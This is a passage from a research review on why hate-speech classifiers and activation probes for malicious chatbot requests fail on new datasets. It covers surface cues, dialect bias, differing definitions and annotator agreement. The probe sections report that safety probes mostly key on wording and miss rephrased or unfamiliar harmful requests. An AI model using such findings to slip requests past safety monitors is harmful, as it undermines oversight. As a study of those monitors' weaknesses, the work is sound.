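To see what this did to a classifier, they collected 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. The FastText model trained on Waseem and Hovy's data flagged 350 of them (70%). The researchers read the tweets and judged at most 25 of the 500 (5%) to be abusive. Even if the model flagged all 25, its precision was at most 25/350, or about 7%.

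Removing 25 topic words from the dataset lowered macro-F1 on held-out tweets from 80.5 to 74.7, so those words account for only part of the original score. The rest could come from real signs of abuse or from other cues. Wiegand and colleagues looked only at the hundred most predictive words and expected more biased words further down the list.

Authorship was even more lopsided, with two accounts writing over 70% of the sexist tweets and a single account writing 99% of the racist ones. FastText was not given the account names, but it could learn these users' writing style and usual topics. *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think* tested the effect of authorship on the two models whose published scores it had found to be inflated. With the errors corrected, F1 was a little under 80 on an ordinary split of the data, but macro-F1 fell below 44 when the models were tested on users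 who were not in the training set.

The same people had labelled the training and test tweets under the same scheme, so conflicting labels between datasets cannot explain that drop. But splitting the data by author changes how much racism each side contains as well as the writing style, because one account wrote over 90% of the racist tweets that Arango and colleagues could still retrieve. Whichever side includes that account, the other has almost no racist tweets. If the account is in the test set, even a classifier that had learned something sensible about sexism would struggle with the racist tweets, because it had barely been trained on any. In a further experiment, they limited the number of tweets per user and added tweets from the Davidson dataset. Transfer to other datasets improved, but the added tweets also brought in new topics, so the limit may not explain all of the improvement.

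### Identity terms and dialect

Names of groups can become cues in the same way. In one dataset that Wiegand and colleagues examined, 14% of the posts are abusive, but almost 80% of the 256 mentions of the word "Jew" are in abusive posts. A classifier trained on this data will lower its errors by treating the word as a sign of abuse. In 2018, Dixon and colleagues found a similar fault in Google's Perspective, a toxicity classifier trained on comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. It gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man" because the training comments often used "gay" as an insult.

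Identity terms are harder to handle than "football". A classifier can ignore "football", but hate speech by definition targets a group, and the group's name is often the only evidence in the post of who the target is. The classifier needs to use the name together with what the post says about the group.

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, tested whether classifiers use dialect as a cue. They trained a simple word-counting classifier on each of five Twitter datasets, then ran all five on tweets from users whose language resembled either African American English or the English of white Americans. Another team had identified these language patterns by matching tweet locations with census data. The classifier trained on Founta's data labelled 11.1% of the tweets in the first group as hate speech and 6.1% in the second.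 For the Davidson dataset, which the same lead author had helped to make, the figures were 4.9% and 1.9%. Nearly all the other comparisons also showed higher rates for the first group. The main exception was the racism label in Waseem and Hovy's data, which the classifier hardly ever used for either group.

The two groups use some words at very different rates, which could account for the gap, so the researchers repeated the comparison using only tweets that contained a particular word. Among tweets with a common insult for women, the classifier trained on Founta's data labelled 7.4% of the first group's tweets as hate speech and 2.7% of the second's. Most of the other gaps shrank but remained, and a few reversed. For example, among tweets containing a variant of a racial slur that many African Americans use casually, the classifier trained on the Davidson dataset labelled 57.8% of the first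 group's tweets as hate speech and 64.5% of the second's.

Davidson and colleagues think keyword sampling is one cause. The Davidson dataset began with a Twitter search for a long list of terms from a hate-speech lexicon. Some terms that African Americans used often were far more common on Twitter than the others, so the search collected a lot of African American English. But Davidson and colleagues had no human labels for the tweets they tested, so they could not rule out a real difference in how often the two groups of tweets were abusive. The annotators may also have been biased. If they marked harmless tweets in the dialect as offensive, a classifier that does the same has correctly learned labels that were wrong.

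A follow-up, *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling* (Davidson and Bhattacharya, 2020), used a statistical method to sort the tweets in Founta's data by topic. Most topics had no association with African American English, but some were both associated with it and disproportionately labelled abusive. The connection between dialect and label therefore seems to depend on particular topics.

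These studies of words, authors and dialect mostly used classifiers that were simple even in 2019. They show that classifiers do learn surface cues and that this can do a lot of damage, but not how much of the problem remains in larger models.

### Transfer between target groups

If classifiers learn words that go with particular targets, they should fail on new targets even when nothing else about the data changes. Yoder, Ng and colleagues (2022) came close to testing this in *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity*. They built a separate collection of posts for each of ten target groups, such as women, Jews, or Muslims and Arabs. Each collection contained equal amounts of hate speech from the same four datasets, and 30% of its posts were hateful, so every test had the same mix of labelling schemes and the same class balance. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on each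 collection five times and averaged the results.

F1 on the hateful class was often above 70 when the target group was the same in training and testing, and below 40 when it was different. Classifiers transferred better within a broad category than across categories. For instance, a classifier trained on hate against one religious group did better on other religious groups than on women. Classifiers also transferred better between socially powerful and less powerful groups than between religious and gender groups, although some theorists have argued that hate against powerful groups is a fundamentally different kind of speech.

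Yoder and colleagues also listed the words most typical of each collection. Most were names for the targeted group, many of them derogatory, which fits the surface-cue explanation. The researchers' choice of harmless posts may have made these names more useful as cues. The harmless posts in each collection either had no annotated target or had the same target as the hateful ones, so a classifier trained on hate against women would have encountered few neutral posts about Muslims.

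But other words on the lists suggest that the classifiers lacked background knowledge. "Oven" and "gas" were typical of hate against Jews, and "bathroom" of hate against LGBTQ+ people. Someone who understood what hate speech is but had never heard of the Holocaust would not recognize a joke about ovens as hateful. The classifiers clearly learned something narrower than hate speech in general, but it is hard to tell from transfer scores alone whether they learned the wrong kind of thing or a reasonable notion of hate with too few facts to apply it.

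### Probes for malicious requests

A sharper test would keep the form of a sentence and remove the harm. The best example so far comes from a related task, detecting when users ask a chatbot for help with something harmful. Many detectors for this task are probes, small classifiers that take some of a language model's activations as input. Activations are the numbers that each layer of the model produces for each token as it processes a request. Training adjusts only the probe and leaves the language model unchanged.

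Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on seven open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe was a support vector machine, which finds a boundary between two classes, trained on the last layer's activations at the last token. Each training set combined one collection of harmless requests with one of malicious requests. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out requests from the same two collections.

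They then tested the probes on collections that were not used in training. The training sets combined harmless requests from Alpaca with malicious ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, and the tests included HarmBench and AdvBench, two widely used sets of malicious requests. The probes caught between 0% and 30.5% of HarmBench and between 0.4% and 43.4% of AdvBench. Larger models did no better. On Dolly, a collection of harmless requests, the probes were right 79% to 95% of the time. The probes therefore treated most unfamiliar requests as harmless, regardless of content.

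Wang and colleagues also trained naive Bayes classifiers, which only compare how often words and short phrases occur in each class. Their accuracy on the home test ranged from 84% to 100% and was usually above 95%. Probes on the first layer, where the model has done very little processing, scored between 94% and 98%. These results show that a classifier could pass the home test without understanding the requests, though they don't prove that the last-layer probes relied on word counts.

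In the main experiment, GPT-4o rewrote the malicious requests, replacing the harmful content but keeping the grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes should have classified these cleaned requests as harmless, but they did so for only 8% to 37% of them, depending on the model and the datasets, and flagged the rest as malicious.

GPT-4o then reworded the cleaned requests so that they no longer followed the pattern of the originals. The table shows the percentage of AdvBench that three of the models classified correctly. The first three rows are for probes trained on AdvBench and Alpaca.

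| Test | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back requests from the same collections | 99.0 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| AdvBench with the harmful content replaced | 24.4 | 20.6 | 26.4 |
| The same cleaned requests, reworded | 82.7 | 96.0 | 99.8 |
| AdvBench, after training on BeaverTailsEval and Alpaca | 34.2 | 41.7 | 43.4 |
| AdvBench, after training on ForbiddenQuestions and Alpaca | 11.9 | 15.2 | 2.3 |
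| AdvBench, asking the model itself with no probe | 99.2 | 99.8 | 99.4 |

The second row is strong evidence for surface cues. The probes usually still flag a sentence after the harm has been removed, as the no-concept explanation predicts. Some of the cleaned sentences are odd because GPT-4o was told to use harmless words that looked or sounded like the ones they replaced, and the probes may have reacted partly to this oddness. But oddness alone seems unlikely to make a probe flag three quarters of the cleaned sentences.

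Rewording the requests in the third row changed the verdicts, so the verdicts must have depended on wording. The row is still weaker evidence than it looks, because a probe that calls most unfamiliar text harmless will be right about reworded harmless requests without recognising that they are harmless. It would be useful to also reword the original malicious requests and see whether the probe still flags them.

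The probes also responded to individual words. They raised false alarms on 40% to 80% of the safe questions in XSTest, such as "How to kill a Python process".

### Did the datasets tie sentence form to the label?

The classifiers could have learned surface cues, because every training set took all its harmless requests from one source and all its malicious requests from another. Any feature that distinguished the two sources, such as punctuation, length or a common opening phrase, also predicted the label perfectly, so nothing in the training data favoured harmfulness over these features.

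This may explain why these probes did worse than chance on AdvBench. Random guessing would catch half of the requests, but one probe caught only 0.4%. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca is a collection of instructions, so a probe trained on that pair could do very well by treating questions as malicious and commands as harmless. AdvBench requests tend to be commands, such as one beginning "Suggest methods for", so this rule would get nearly all of them wrong. None of the experiments isolates the rule, and it can't explain all the results. Probes trained on AdvBench and Alpaca, where both sides contain commands, also flagged most of the cleaned requests, so they must have relied on some finer difference in phrasing.

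So the study shows what a probe learns when form and harm are perfectly correlated in its training data, but not what it would learn if they weren't. One way to find out would be to include the cleaned requests in the training data, labelled harmless, so that the probe could no longer infer the label from form alone.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) used more varied training data, about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. Some datasets contain only malicious prompts, some only harmless ones, and some both. Fomin left out each dataset in turn, trained a probe on the others and tested it on the one left out. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models that Wang and colleagues had used, now caught 90.8% of the prompts in AdvBench but only 42.8% of those in HarmBench.

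Variety in the training data evidently helps, but part of the AdvBench result arises because AdvBench resembles HarmBench, so the probe could learn from one when Fomin left out the other. When Fomin left out both, accuracy on the two together fell from about 71% to 45%. Accuracy also fell on left-out datasets that mix malicious and harmless prompts, where a probe can't label a prompt just by recognising its source. On one such dataset, in which half the prompts are malicious, accuracy was 94.5% when the training data included prompts from the same source and 69.1% when it didn't.

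### Removing the cues

If cues cause the failure, removing them should reduce it. Fomin tried this with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally each feature stands for one recognisable thing, such as role-play or the formatting of an email. A probe trained on these features gives each one a weight, and Fomin compared the weight in the full training set with the weight after leaving out a dataset:

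retention = lowest weight after leaving out any one dataset / weight with all datasets

If a feature's weight falls from 2.0 with all the datasets to 0.4 without one of them, its retention is 0.2, and most of its apparent value came from that dataset. Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By this standard, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features on Llama were shortcuts, as were 22 of 50 on Gemma-3-27B. These counts depend heavily on the cut-off, and on Llama a cut-off of 0.3 gives 7 shortcuts while 0.7 gives 28.

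Removing the 14 shortcuts on Llama changed the average AUC on left-out datasets by only 0.1 points. On Gemma, removing the 22 shortcuts raised accuracy by 0.7 points. The gap that Fomin wanted to explain was much larger. For the main Llama probe, AUC was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets and 0.912 when they came from different ones. For other models, the gap reached 16.5 points. So Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

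This result doesn't rule out a role for cues. If several features carry the same cue, a probe that loses one can use another, and Fomin thinks this redundancy explains the result. A separate classifier used the features to identify which of the 18 datasets a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy, so they held plenty of information about the source.

In another experiment, Fomin removed the 16 directions in Llama's activations that best identified the dataset. Accuracy on left-out datasets fell by 1.75 points, whereas removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. The effects on individual datasets ranged from a gain of 21 points to a loss of 34. Some of the removed directions apparently also helped the probe recognise malicious prompts. A model may not represent the cue and the concept separately, in which case removing the cue would also damage the concept.

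### What a model represents and what a probe uses

To test whether language models understand harmfulness at all, Wang and colleagues prompted three of the models they had probed to say whether each request was safe. The models correctly classified 96.5% to 100% of the requests in Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. Probes on the same models had flagged as few as 2% of the AdvBench requests as harmful.

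This seriously weakens the inference from "the probe uses cues" to "the model has no concept". A probe uses whatever separated the classes in its training data, and the model may represent other things that the probe ignores. Here the models could evidently work out which requests were harmful, since they answered correctly when asked. But Wang and colleagues gave them the original datasets, not the cleaned requests, so we don't know whether the models would also have called "How to make a bread" harmless or whether they too were relying on alarming words.

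The probes' low accuracy may also understate how much they detected. Accuracy depends on the threshold for flagging a request, and a threshold that suits one dataset may be wrong for another. Suppose a probe gives three harmless requests scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and two malicious ones 0.25 and 0.4. With a threshold of 0.5, it misses both malicious requests. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the fraction of pairs of one malicious and one harmless request in which the malicious one scores higher, which here is five out of six, or 0.83. Fomin found that the best threshold varied from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another. Some of the near-zero accuracies in the earlier study could therefore come from probes that ranked requests fairly well but used the wrong threshold.

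*Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026), also from Zenity, used AUC to study how the choice of readout affects transfer. David and Fomin added a short instruction after each request to classify it as malicious or benign, and read the model's activations at the end of the instruction. For comparison, they tried other additions, including an irrelevant fact about the ocean and an instruction to classify the request as "A" or "B" without saying what the letters meant.

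One analysis used no trained probe. It subtracted the average activations for harmless requests from the average for malicious ones, then scored new requests by how far their activations lay along the resulting direction. It computed this direction from all but one source of malicious requests and tested it on the remaining source. On Gemma-4-12B, AUC was 0.74 with nothing added and about 0.93 with an addition. Without an addition, the directions for different sources were nearly unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.18 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). With a classification instruction, the average similarity was 0.90.

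The same model therefore appears to have either several separate notions of a malicious request or one common notion, depending on where in the text the researchers read its activations. However, the improvement to 0.93 occurred with any added text, so it did not depend on asking for a classification. The other two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, had little room to improve because they started at 0.93 and 0.96 with no added text.

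Trained probes gained less, at most about 4 points of AUC on average. Asking for a classification did matter for these probes on two of the three models, but saying what to classify hardly did. On Llama, the instruction that named the malicious and benign classes added 3.8 points, the one with the meaningless letters added 3.6, and the fact about the ocean added nothing. Naming the classes had a clear advantage over the letters only when the researchers allowed very few false alarms. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless requests, naming the classes raised the share of malicious requests caught on Llama by almost 20 points, while the letters lowered it by 8.

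If an instruction with meaningless labels improves transfer as much as one about malice, better transfer is not good evidence that a probe has found the concept of malice. David and Fomin make the same point and don't claim that their probe detects harmfulness. Their results show that a probe can transfer badly even when the model represents the distinction, and can transfer better without anyone knowing what it detects.

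In the hate-speech classifiers, the model is harder to separate from the readout, because fine-tuning changes the model's activations as well as the final layer. But there is a hint of the same pattern. Llama3-8B transferred poorly when Cheremetiev and colleagues fine-tuned it on one set of tweets, but did well on three other datasets when Shubeli and colleagues gave it only a prompt and two examples. The datasets and scores were different, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that some classifiers fail on new data because of the features they learned to use from a narrow training set, even when the underlying model could have done better.

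## The explanation that datasets label different things

A classifier could correctly learn what one dataset's annotators meant by "hate speech" and still fail on a second dataset whose annotators meant something different. Researchers often make this point by calling hate speech subjective. That can mean at least four things, and each predicts a different pattern of failure.

Annotators may make mistakes. Suppose a classifier judges 90% of posts correctly, and a random 10% of the labels in every dataset are wrong. It will then match the labels on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of posts in any dataset, including its own. Random mistakes therefore explain a lower score on a second dataset only if that dataset has more of them. Consistent mistakes, such as a bias against one dialect, can lower the score even without being more common there, because a classifier can learn them, and its judgments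 will then differ from the labels of annotators who did not make them.

Each team may instead apply a clear definition of its own. In that case, the errors should fall on posts where the definitions differ, and their direction should be predictable. Suppose 100 posts in a test set are hateful under definition B, and only 60 of those are hateful under the narrower definition A. A classifier that applies A perfectly has 100% precision and 60% recall when scored against B's labels. One that applies B perfectly has 60% precision and 100% recall when scored against A's labels. F1 on the hateful class is 0.75 in both cases, so readers can't tell from F1 alone which definition is broader.

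People who fully understand the term may also disagree about where it applies, even after hearing each other's reasons. If so, annotators should disagree within datasets as well as between them, mostly about borderline posts, and a classifier trained on one dataset should still correctly label clear cases in another.

Finally, the concept may be incoherent, meaning that no consistent rule could match how people apply it. If so, even careful annotators with detailed instructions should keep contradicting one another. A classifier could still score well on its own dataset, but only by learning something other than hate speech.

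### Points on which definitions differ

*Hate Speech Criteria* (Khurana, Vermeulen et al., 2022) draws on law and social science to list five matters that a definition of hate speech should settle. One is which groups can be targets. Belgian criminal law, for instance, protects people on the basis of their language, but Dutch law does not. Another is whether to count dominant groups, those that a society's institutions generally favour. A definition can include them, exclude them, or count only serious cases such as calls for violence against them. The speaker's identity may matter too, since a member of a group may be reclaiming a slur.

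How the post refers to the group also matters. "They should lock you up!" is threatening, but Khurana and colleagues would not call it hate speech, even if it is addressed to a member of a protected group, unless it ends with a slur for that group. Finally, the post's possible consequences matter. Most definitions cover inciting violence or hatred, but they differ on whether to include inciting discrimination and plain insults to a group.

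Few teams settle all of this. Khurana and colleagues examined 20 definitions from English datasets. None took the speaker into account, 14 didn't specify how a post has to refer to the group, and only five made clear whether attacks on dominant groups count.

A later paper, *DEFVERIFY* (Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens, 2024), broke down the definitions of six widely used datasets in the same way, but left out the speaker because the datasets contain no information about speakers. The table shows part of the breakdown.

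| Dataset | Attacks on dominant groups | Inciting violence | Insulting a group | Stereotypes and slurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamically Generated Hate | excluded | included | included | included |
| Waseem and Hovy | excluded | included | included | included |
| Measuring Hate Speech | included | included | not mentioned | not mentioned |
| Davidson | not mentioned | included | included | not mentioned |
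| Founta | not mentioned | not mentioned | included | not mentioned |
| HateXplain | included | not mentioned | not mentioned | not mentioned |

The post "white men are trash" can count as hateful in HateXplain and Measuring Hate Speech, which both allow men and white people as targets. It does not count under the definition for Dynamically Generated Hate, which excludes both groups, or under Waseem and Hovy's, which covers only minorities. With Davidson or Founta, the annotators have to decide whether it counts.

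The two datasets also treat slurs differently. The first of Waseem and Hovy's eleven criteria is that a tweet uses a sexist or racial slur. The Davidson team told annotators that no word, however offensive, was enough on its own to make a tweet hateful, and gave quoting rap lyrics as an example of harmless use. A tweet that quotes a lyric containing a sexist slur therefore meets Waseem and Hovy's definition but not the Davidson team's. This may be one reason classifiers trained on either dataset do badly on the other.

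So the definitions conflict in places, but the table has more gaps than conflicts. Where a definition doesn't cover a case, the label depends on the annotator. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, surveyed 135 datasets in 36 languages and found that 17% reported no definition, 53% borrowed an earlier one, and 30% had their own. They see every definition as a simplification that researchers built for a purpose and that can be valid for that purpose, so they don't regard the variety as a fault. If they are right, two datasets may transfer badly to each other even when neither team did anything wrong.

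A dataset's definition may also fail to describe its own posts. *The Unseen Targets of Hate* (Yu, Sen and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 492 datasets and then searched 15 well-known ones for words that name target groups. Among the posts with a match, up to 16% concerned a kind of target missing from the dataset's definition, its procedure or both. The figure is approximate because only 21 of the 33 matches checked were correct.

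### Whether the same label covers similar posts

The names of the labels are also a poor guide to what they cover. *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior (2018)*, which introduced Founta's dataset, reports that earlier teams used labels for inappropriate speech interchangeably or picked them more or less at random. In *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?*, Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2020) tried to measure the resulting inconsistency across six datasets, including Waseem and Hovy, Davidson, HatEval and the Wikipedia comments from Kaggle. They averaged the word vectors in each post, then averaged the posts under each label to get a single point for that label. The distance between two points shows how much the posts under the two labels differ in vocabulary.

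Davidson's hate speech label was closest to Wikipedia's "identity hate" label and HatEval's hate speech label, and further from Waseem and Hovy's. Waseem and Hovy's sexism label was closer to Wikipedia's general "toxic" label than to the misogyny label in a misogyny dataset. The umbrella labels "toxic" on Wikipedia and "aggression" in a set of Facebook posts were not close at all. Fortuna and colleagues concluded that researchers define what should be the same concept in many different ways, and that most of the datasets are incompatible.

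The distances don't quite support that conclusion, because they compare the posts, not the definitions used to label them. If two teams applied an identical definition, one to tweets about football and the other to tweets about immigration, the posts they labeled hateful would still be far apart. A second measure in the study, the similarity of posts under a single label, has the same problem. Posts under Waseem and Hovy's racism label were the most similar, which Fortuna and colleagues took as a sign of a well-defined category. But one account wrote nearly all of those tweets, and a single author's posts would look similar under almost any definition.

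They also ran Google's Perspective classifier on each label, mixing the labelled posts with harmless ones from the same dataset. Its F1 for hate speech was lower on HatEval than on Davidson, and lower still on the Wikipedia comments, although Perspective's makers had also produced the Wikipedia labels. Class balance must explain part of the difference, because Davidson has about one hateful tweet for every three harmless ones, while hateful comments are a small fraction of the Wikipedia set.

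### Posts that people labelled more than once

Studies in which several people label the same post avoid these problems. The clearest cases arose by accident, when a dataset included the same post more than once. In *On Analyzing Annotation Consistency in Online Abusive Behavior Datasets*, Awal, Cao and colleagues (2020) found that retweets made up more than a tenth of Founta's dataset and that most of them had inconsistent labels. In one pair of identical retweets, the first is labelled "hate" and the second "normal". Both went through the same labelling scheme, so a difference in definition cannot explain the mismatch. Awal and colleagues suspect that different annotators saw the two copies.

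The rest of their evidence is weaker. They trained five simple classifiers on each of three datasets (Founta, Davidson, and an enlarged version of Waseem and Hovy's), picked out the tweets that at least three of the five got wrong, and looked up the most similar tweet in the same dataset. For Davidson's hateful tweets, the most similar tweet was labelled "offensive" 81% of the time, but 77% of all tweets in the dataset have that label, so a tweet drawn at random would have it almost as often. For sexist tweets in Waseem and Hovy's data, the most similar tweet was neither sexist nor racist in 53% of cases, compared with 74% of tweets in the whole dataset. A tweet can also count as the most similar just because it shares an unusual word. The method is useful for finding posts to recheck, but not for estimating how many labels are wrong.

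Ross, Rist and colleagues measured agreement between annotators directly in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (2017). They collected German tweets about the refugee crisis by searching for ten hashtags, such as #RefugeesNotWelcome. Six researchers who knew the published definitions labelled the tweets, with two labelling each one. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.38. Alpha is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Krippendorff recommends an alpha of at least 0.80, or 0.66 where some uncertainty is acceptable.

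Ross and colleagues then showed 20 of the tweets to 56 members of the public. They randomly assigned 25 people to see Twitter's definition of hateful conduct above every tweet and gave the other 31 no definition. Everyone said whether each tweet was hate speech, whether Twitter should ban it, and how offensive it was. People who saw the definition wanted to ban 32.6% of the tweets, compared with 17.6% for the others. But the definition did not consistently raise agreement within the groups, and alpha was between 0.18 and 0.29 across the questions and groups.

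Individuals in the same survey disagreed a great deal, but the two groups put the tweets in nearly the same order. Ross and colleagues calculated the share of each group that called each tweet hate speech, and the two sets of shares had a correlation of 0.895 across the 20 tweets. The most likely explanation is that people share a rough sense of which tweets are worse than others but differ over where hate speech begins, although 20 tweets is a small sample.

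If datasets differed only in where they drew that line, a classifier that had learned the common scale would still put a second dataset's posts in the right order, so its AUC would stay high. But when Shubeli and colleagues trained BERT on one of Davidson, HatEval and HateXplain and tested it on another, its AUC averaged only 0.672. Either those datasets differ in more than their thresholds, or a classifier trained on one threshold learns little about the order of posts beyond it.

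Two teams using the same definition could also produce conflicting labels if they recruit different annotators. In 2016 Waseem, who now publishes as Talat, compared labels from feminist activists with labels from crowdworkers, and Khurana and colleagues cite the study as evidence that expertise affects how people annotate.

### Datasets that enforce one view and datasets that record many

Low agreement among annotators is a fault only if the team wanted a single standard. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two aims. In descriptive annotation, the team asks for the annotators' own opinions, as in a survey. In prescriptive annotation, the team writes one view into detailed guidelines and asks the annotators to apply it even if they disagree. A researcher studying public opinion would want a descriptive dataset,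 while a company enforcing its own content policy needs a prescriptive one. Röttger and colleagues argue that most teams never chose between the two and produced datasets that serve neither aim well.

To show the difference, they recruited 60 crowdworkers in Britain and split them at random into three groups of 20. Every group labelled the same 200 tweets from the Davidson dataset, all of which had split the original three annotators two to one. One group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" Another used detailed guidelines to decide whether each tweet met the criteria for hate speech. The control group answered the same question about criteria but had only a short definition of hate speech as abusive speech that targets a protected group or its members.

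| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Own opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa, like alpha, corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the opinion group, chance would produce about 67% agreement, so kappa was (0.739 − 0.674) / (1 − 0.674) = 0.20. With detailed guidelines, kappa was almost four times as high. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the concept is incoherent, because 20 ordinary people consistently applied one version of it to tweets chosen for being difficult. It doesn't follow that the guidelines were correct, or that another team would have written similar ones.

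The control group, which had only a short definition, matters more for transfer. Its members agreed no better than people giving their own opinions, and they disagreed about much the same tweets. So a short definition seems to leave annotators applying their personal views. The Davidson team gave its annotators a brief definition and an explanatory paragraph, and Röttger and colleagues classify that dataset, like Waseem and Hovy's, as neither descriptive nor prescriptive. They rate Founta's as moderately prescriptive. Of the datasets that feature heavily in the transfer results, only Dynamically Generated Hate, which had long guidelines and an expert to settle disagreements, is fully prescriptive.

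When annotators apply their own views, a majority vote among three of them is a small opinion poll. Suppose 60% of the available annotators would call a certain post hateful. A panel of three will then label it hateful about 65% of the time, and two separate panels will give it the same label only 54% of the time. If 90% would call it hateful, two panels agree 95% of the time. Two datasets could thus use the same definition, draw annotators from the same population, and still conflict on many borderline posts. This disagreement limits any classifier's score on such posts in its own dataset as well as in the other one, so it explains little of the gap between the two scores.

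### Whether the concept itself is in dispute

The philosopher Alexander Brown, in *What Is Hate Speech?* (2017), argues that the term has no single meaning. People apply it to slurs, incitement, false claims that defame a group and much else, and he finds no feature common to all of these. Even hatred is not essential, since someone can degrade a group without feeling any. The cases share a family resemblance, Ludwig Wittgenstein's term for the way that games are alike. Chess resembles draughts and draughts resembles some card games, but nothing is common to all games and only to games. Brown thinks that anyone who wants to combat hate speech should expect to need different measures for different kinds, but he does not conclude that the term is useless.

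If Brown is right, we should expect poor transfer even when labels don't conflict. One team might collect mostly slurs and another mostly defamatory stereotypes. Even if each team agreed with all of the other's labels, a classifier trained on the first dataset would still miss the stereotypes because it had seen few of them. This fits the finding by Yoder and colleagues that classifiers fail on new target groups even when the mix of labelling schemes stays the same.

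W. B. Gallie's *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956) describes a different situation, in which people argue over the proper use of a term and no argument could settle the dispute. His examples include art and democracy. He lists seven conditions for such a concept. It must be evaluative, and the thing being valued must have several parts, which people can rank differently. The concept must also be open to revision as circumstances change, and each side must know that the others reject its usage. Finally, all sides must trace their usage back to an exemplar whose authority they accept, and it must be plausible that their competition helps sustain or develop what was good in that exemplar.

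Hate speech meets Gallie's first five conditions fairly well, if we extend them from concepts that praise to concepts that condemn. People can agree that intent, harm and the target's standing all matter but weigh them differently, which is why they disagree about whether "white men are trash" is hate speech. The last two conditions fit badly, because although everyone may accept Nazi propaganda as a clear case of hate speech, the people who dispute the concept aren't trying to carry on its achievements. Gallie added these two conditions to distinguish contested concepts from confused ones, so his account alone doesn't show which kind hate speech is. The annotators' agreement, with a kappa of 0.78, is better evidence that the concept isn't confused.

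One reply to both philosophers is that legislatures and courts draw lines anyway. Dutch law, for example, protects the members of a religion but allows many attacks on the religion itself. Waseem and Hovy's criteria count support for the hashtag #BanIslam as offensive, and Khurana and colleagues use the same hashtag to show how hard the Dutch distinction can be to apply. They add that courts struggle to interpret such laws consistently, and that politicians get more latitude in public debate. Such laws show that people can agree on a workable line in one place for one purpose. That is enough for a classifier to do its job, but transfer between two datasets also requires both teams to have drawn roughly the same line.

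### Whether classifiers follow their own dataset's definition

If different definitions were the main cause of failure, a classifier should at least follow the definition behind its own training data. Khurana and colleagues tested this in *DEFVERIFY* with the six datasets in the table of definitions above. They fine-tuned RoBERTa and fBERT (a version of BERT for detecting offensive language) on each dataset, using five random seeds. They kept the separate class for offensive or abusive posts in datasets that had one.

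The test posts came from HateCheck, which consists of short, plain sentences that a competent classifier should get right. Khurana and colleagues left out the cases with spelling mistakes and marked each remaining case with the group it targets, how it refers to that group and what it incites. They also wrote cases about men and white people, and added about 120 with swearing, threats or personal insults unrelated to any group. These marks let them adjust the correct answers to each dataset's definition. They expected accuracy of around 80% or better on the aspects of hate speech that a definition covered.

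The models did reasonably well on their own datasets, with macro-F1 between roughly 68 and 83, but much worse on the adjusted HateCheck. Those trained on Davidson should have caught incitement to violence, incitement to hatred and group insults, but did well only on incitement to violence. Those trained on HateXplain missed most hateful cases of every kind. Those trained on Measuring Hate Speech missed many attacks on groups the dataset's definition covers, including dominant groups. Those trained on Waseem and Hovy's data correctly did not flag attacks on groups outside the dataset's definition, but they labelled most racist cases as sexist and most sexist cases as neither.

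Only the models trained on Dynamically Generated Hate mostly followed their dataset's definition, and even they flagged attacks on white people, which the definition excludes. They may have done better because this dataset is the most prescriptive of the six, with detailed guidelines and expert checks that help keep labels consistent with the definition. But the models also benefited from balanced classes and deliberately hard posts, and some of the dataset's creators also made HateCheck.

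Part of the shortfall in three of the datasets comes from their extra class for offensive or abusive posts, which models sometimes assign to hateful posts. When Khurana and colleagues removed the offensive or abusive posts from Davidson, Founta and HateXplain and retrained fBERT, accuracy rose on most aspects, though the models trained on HateXplain still struggled with incitement to discrimination.

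They then searched the training data for words connected with the failures and found several causes. Waseem and Hovy's data often lacked relevant posts. Only 0.8% of the training tweets mentioned trans people, and just two of those were labelled sexist. The word "black" appeared in 64 tweets, 11 of them labelled racist. Some labels were plainly wrong, such as "racism" on a tweet saying that a woman must be obedient. In Dynamically Generated Hate, 746 training posts containing "white" were hateful and 394 were not, largely because many of the hateful ones proclaimed white superiority. The models had apparently learned to treat the word as a sign of hate, a surface cue of the kind that Wiegand and colleagues found in other data. In Measuring Hate Speech, annotators had marked one post calling men trash as hateful and two very similar ones as harmless.

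Khurana and colleagues also ran a cross-dataset test with fBERT. Classifiers showed no pattern of transferring well between datasets with similar definitions, which would be expected if definitions governed transfer. The classifier trained on Dynamically Generated Hate was the best on every dataset, although the researchers had expected it to suit Waseem and Hovy's data in particular, because the two definitions overlap almost completely. It did especially well on Davidson and HateXplain, where it caught 90% and 95% of the hateful posts. Classifiers trained on the other datasets did badly on almost every dataset.

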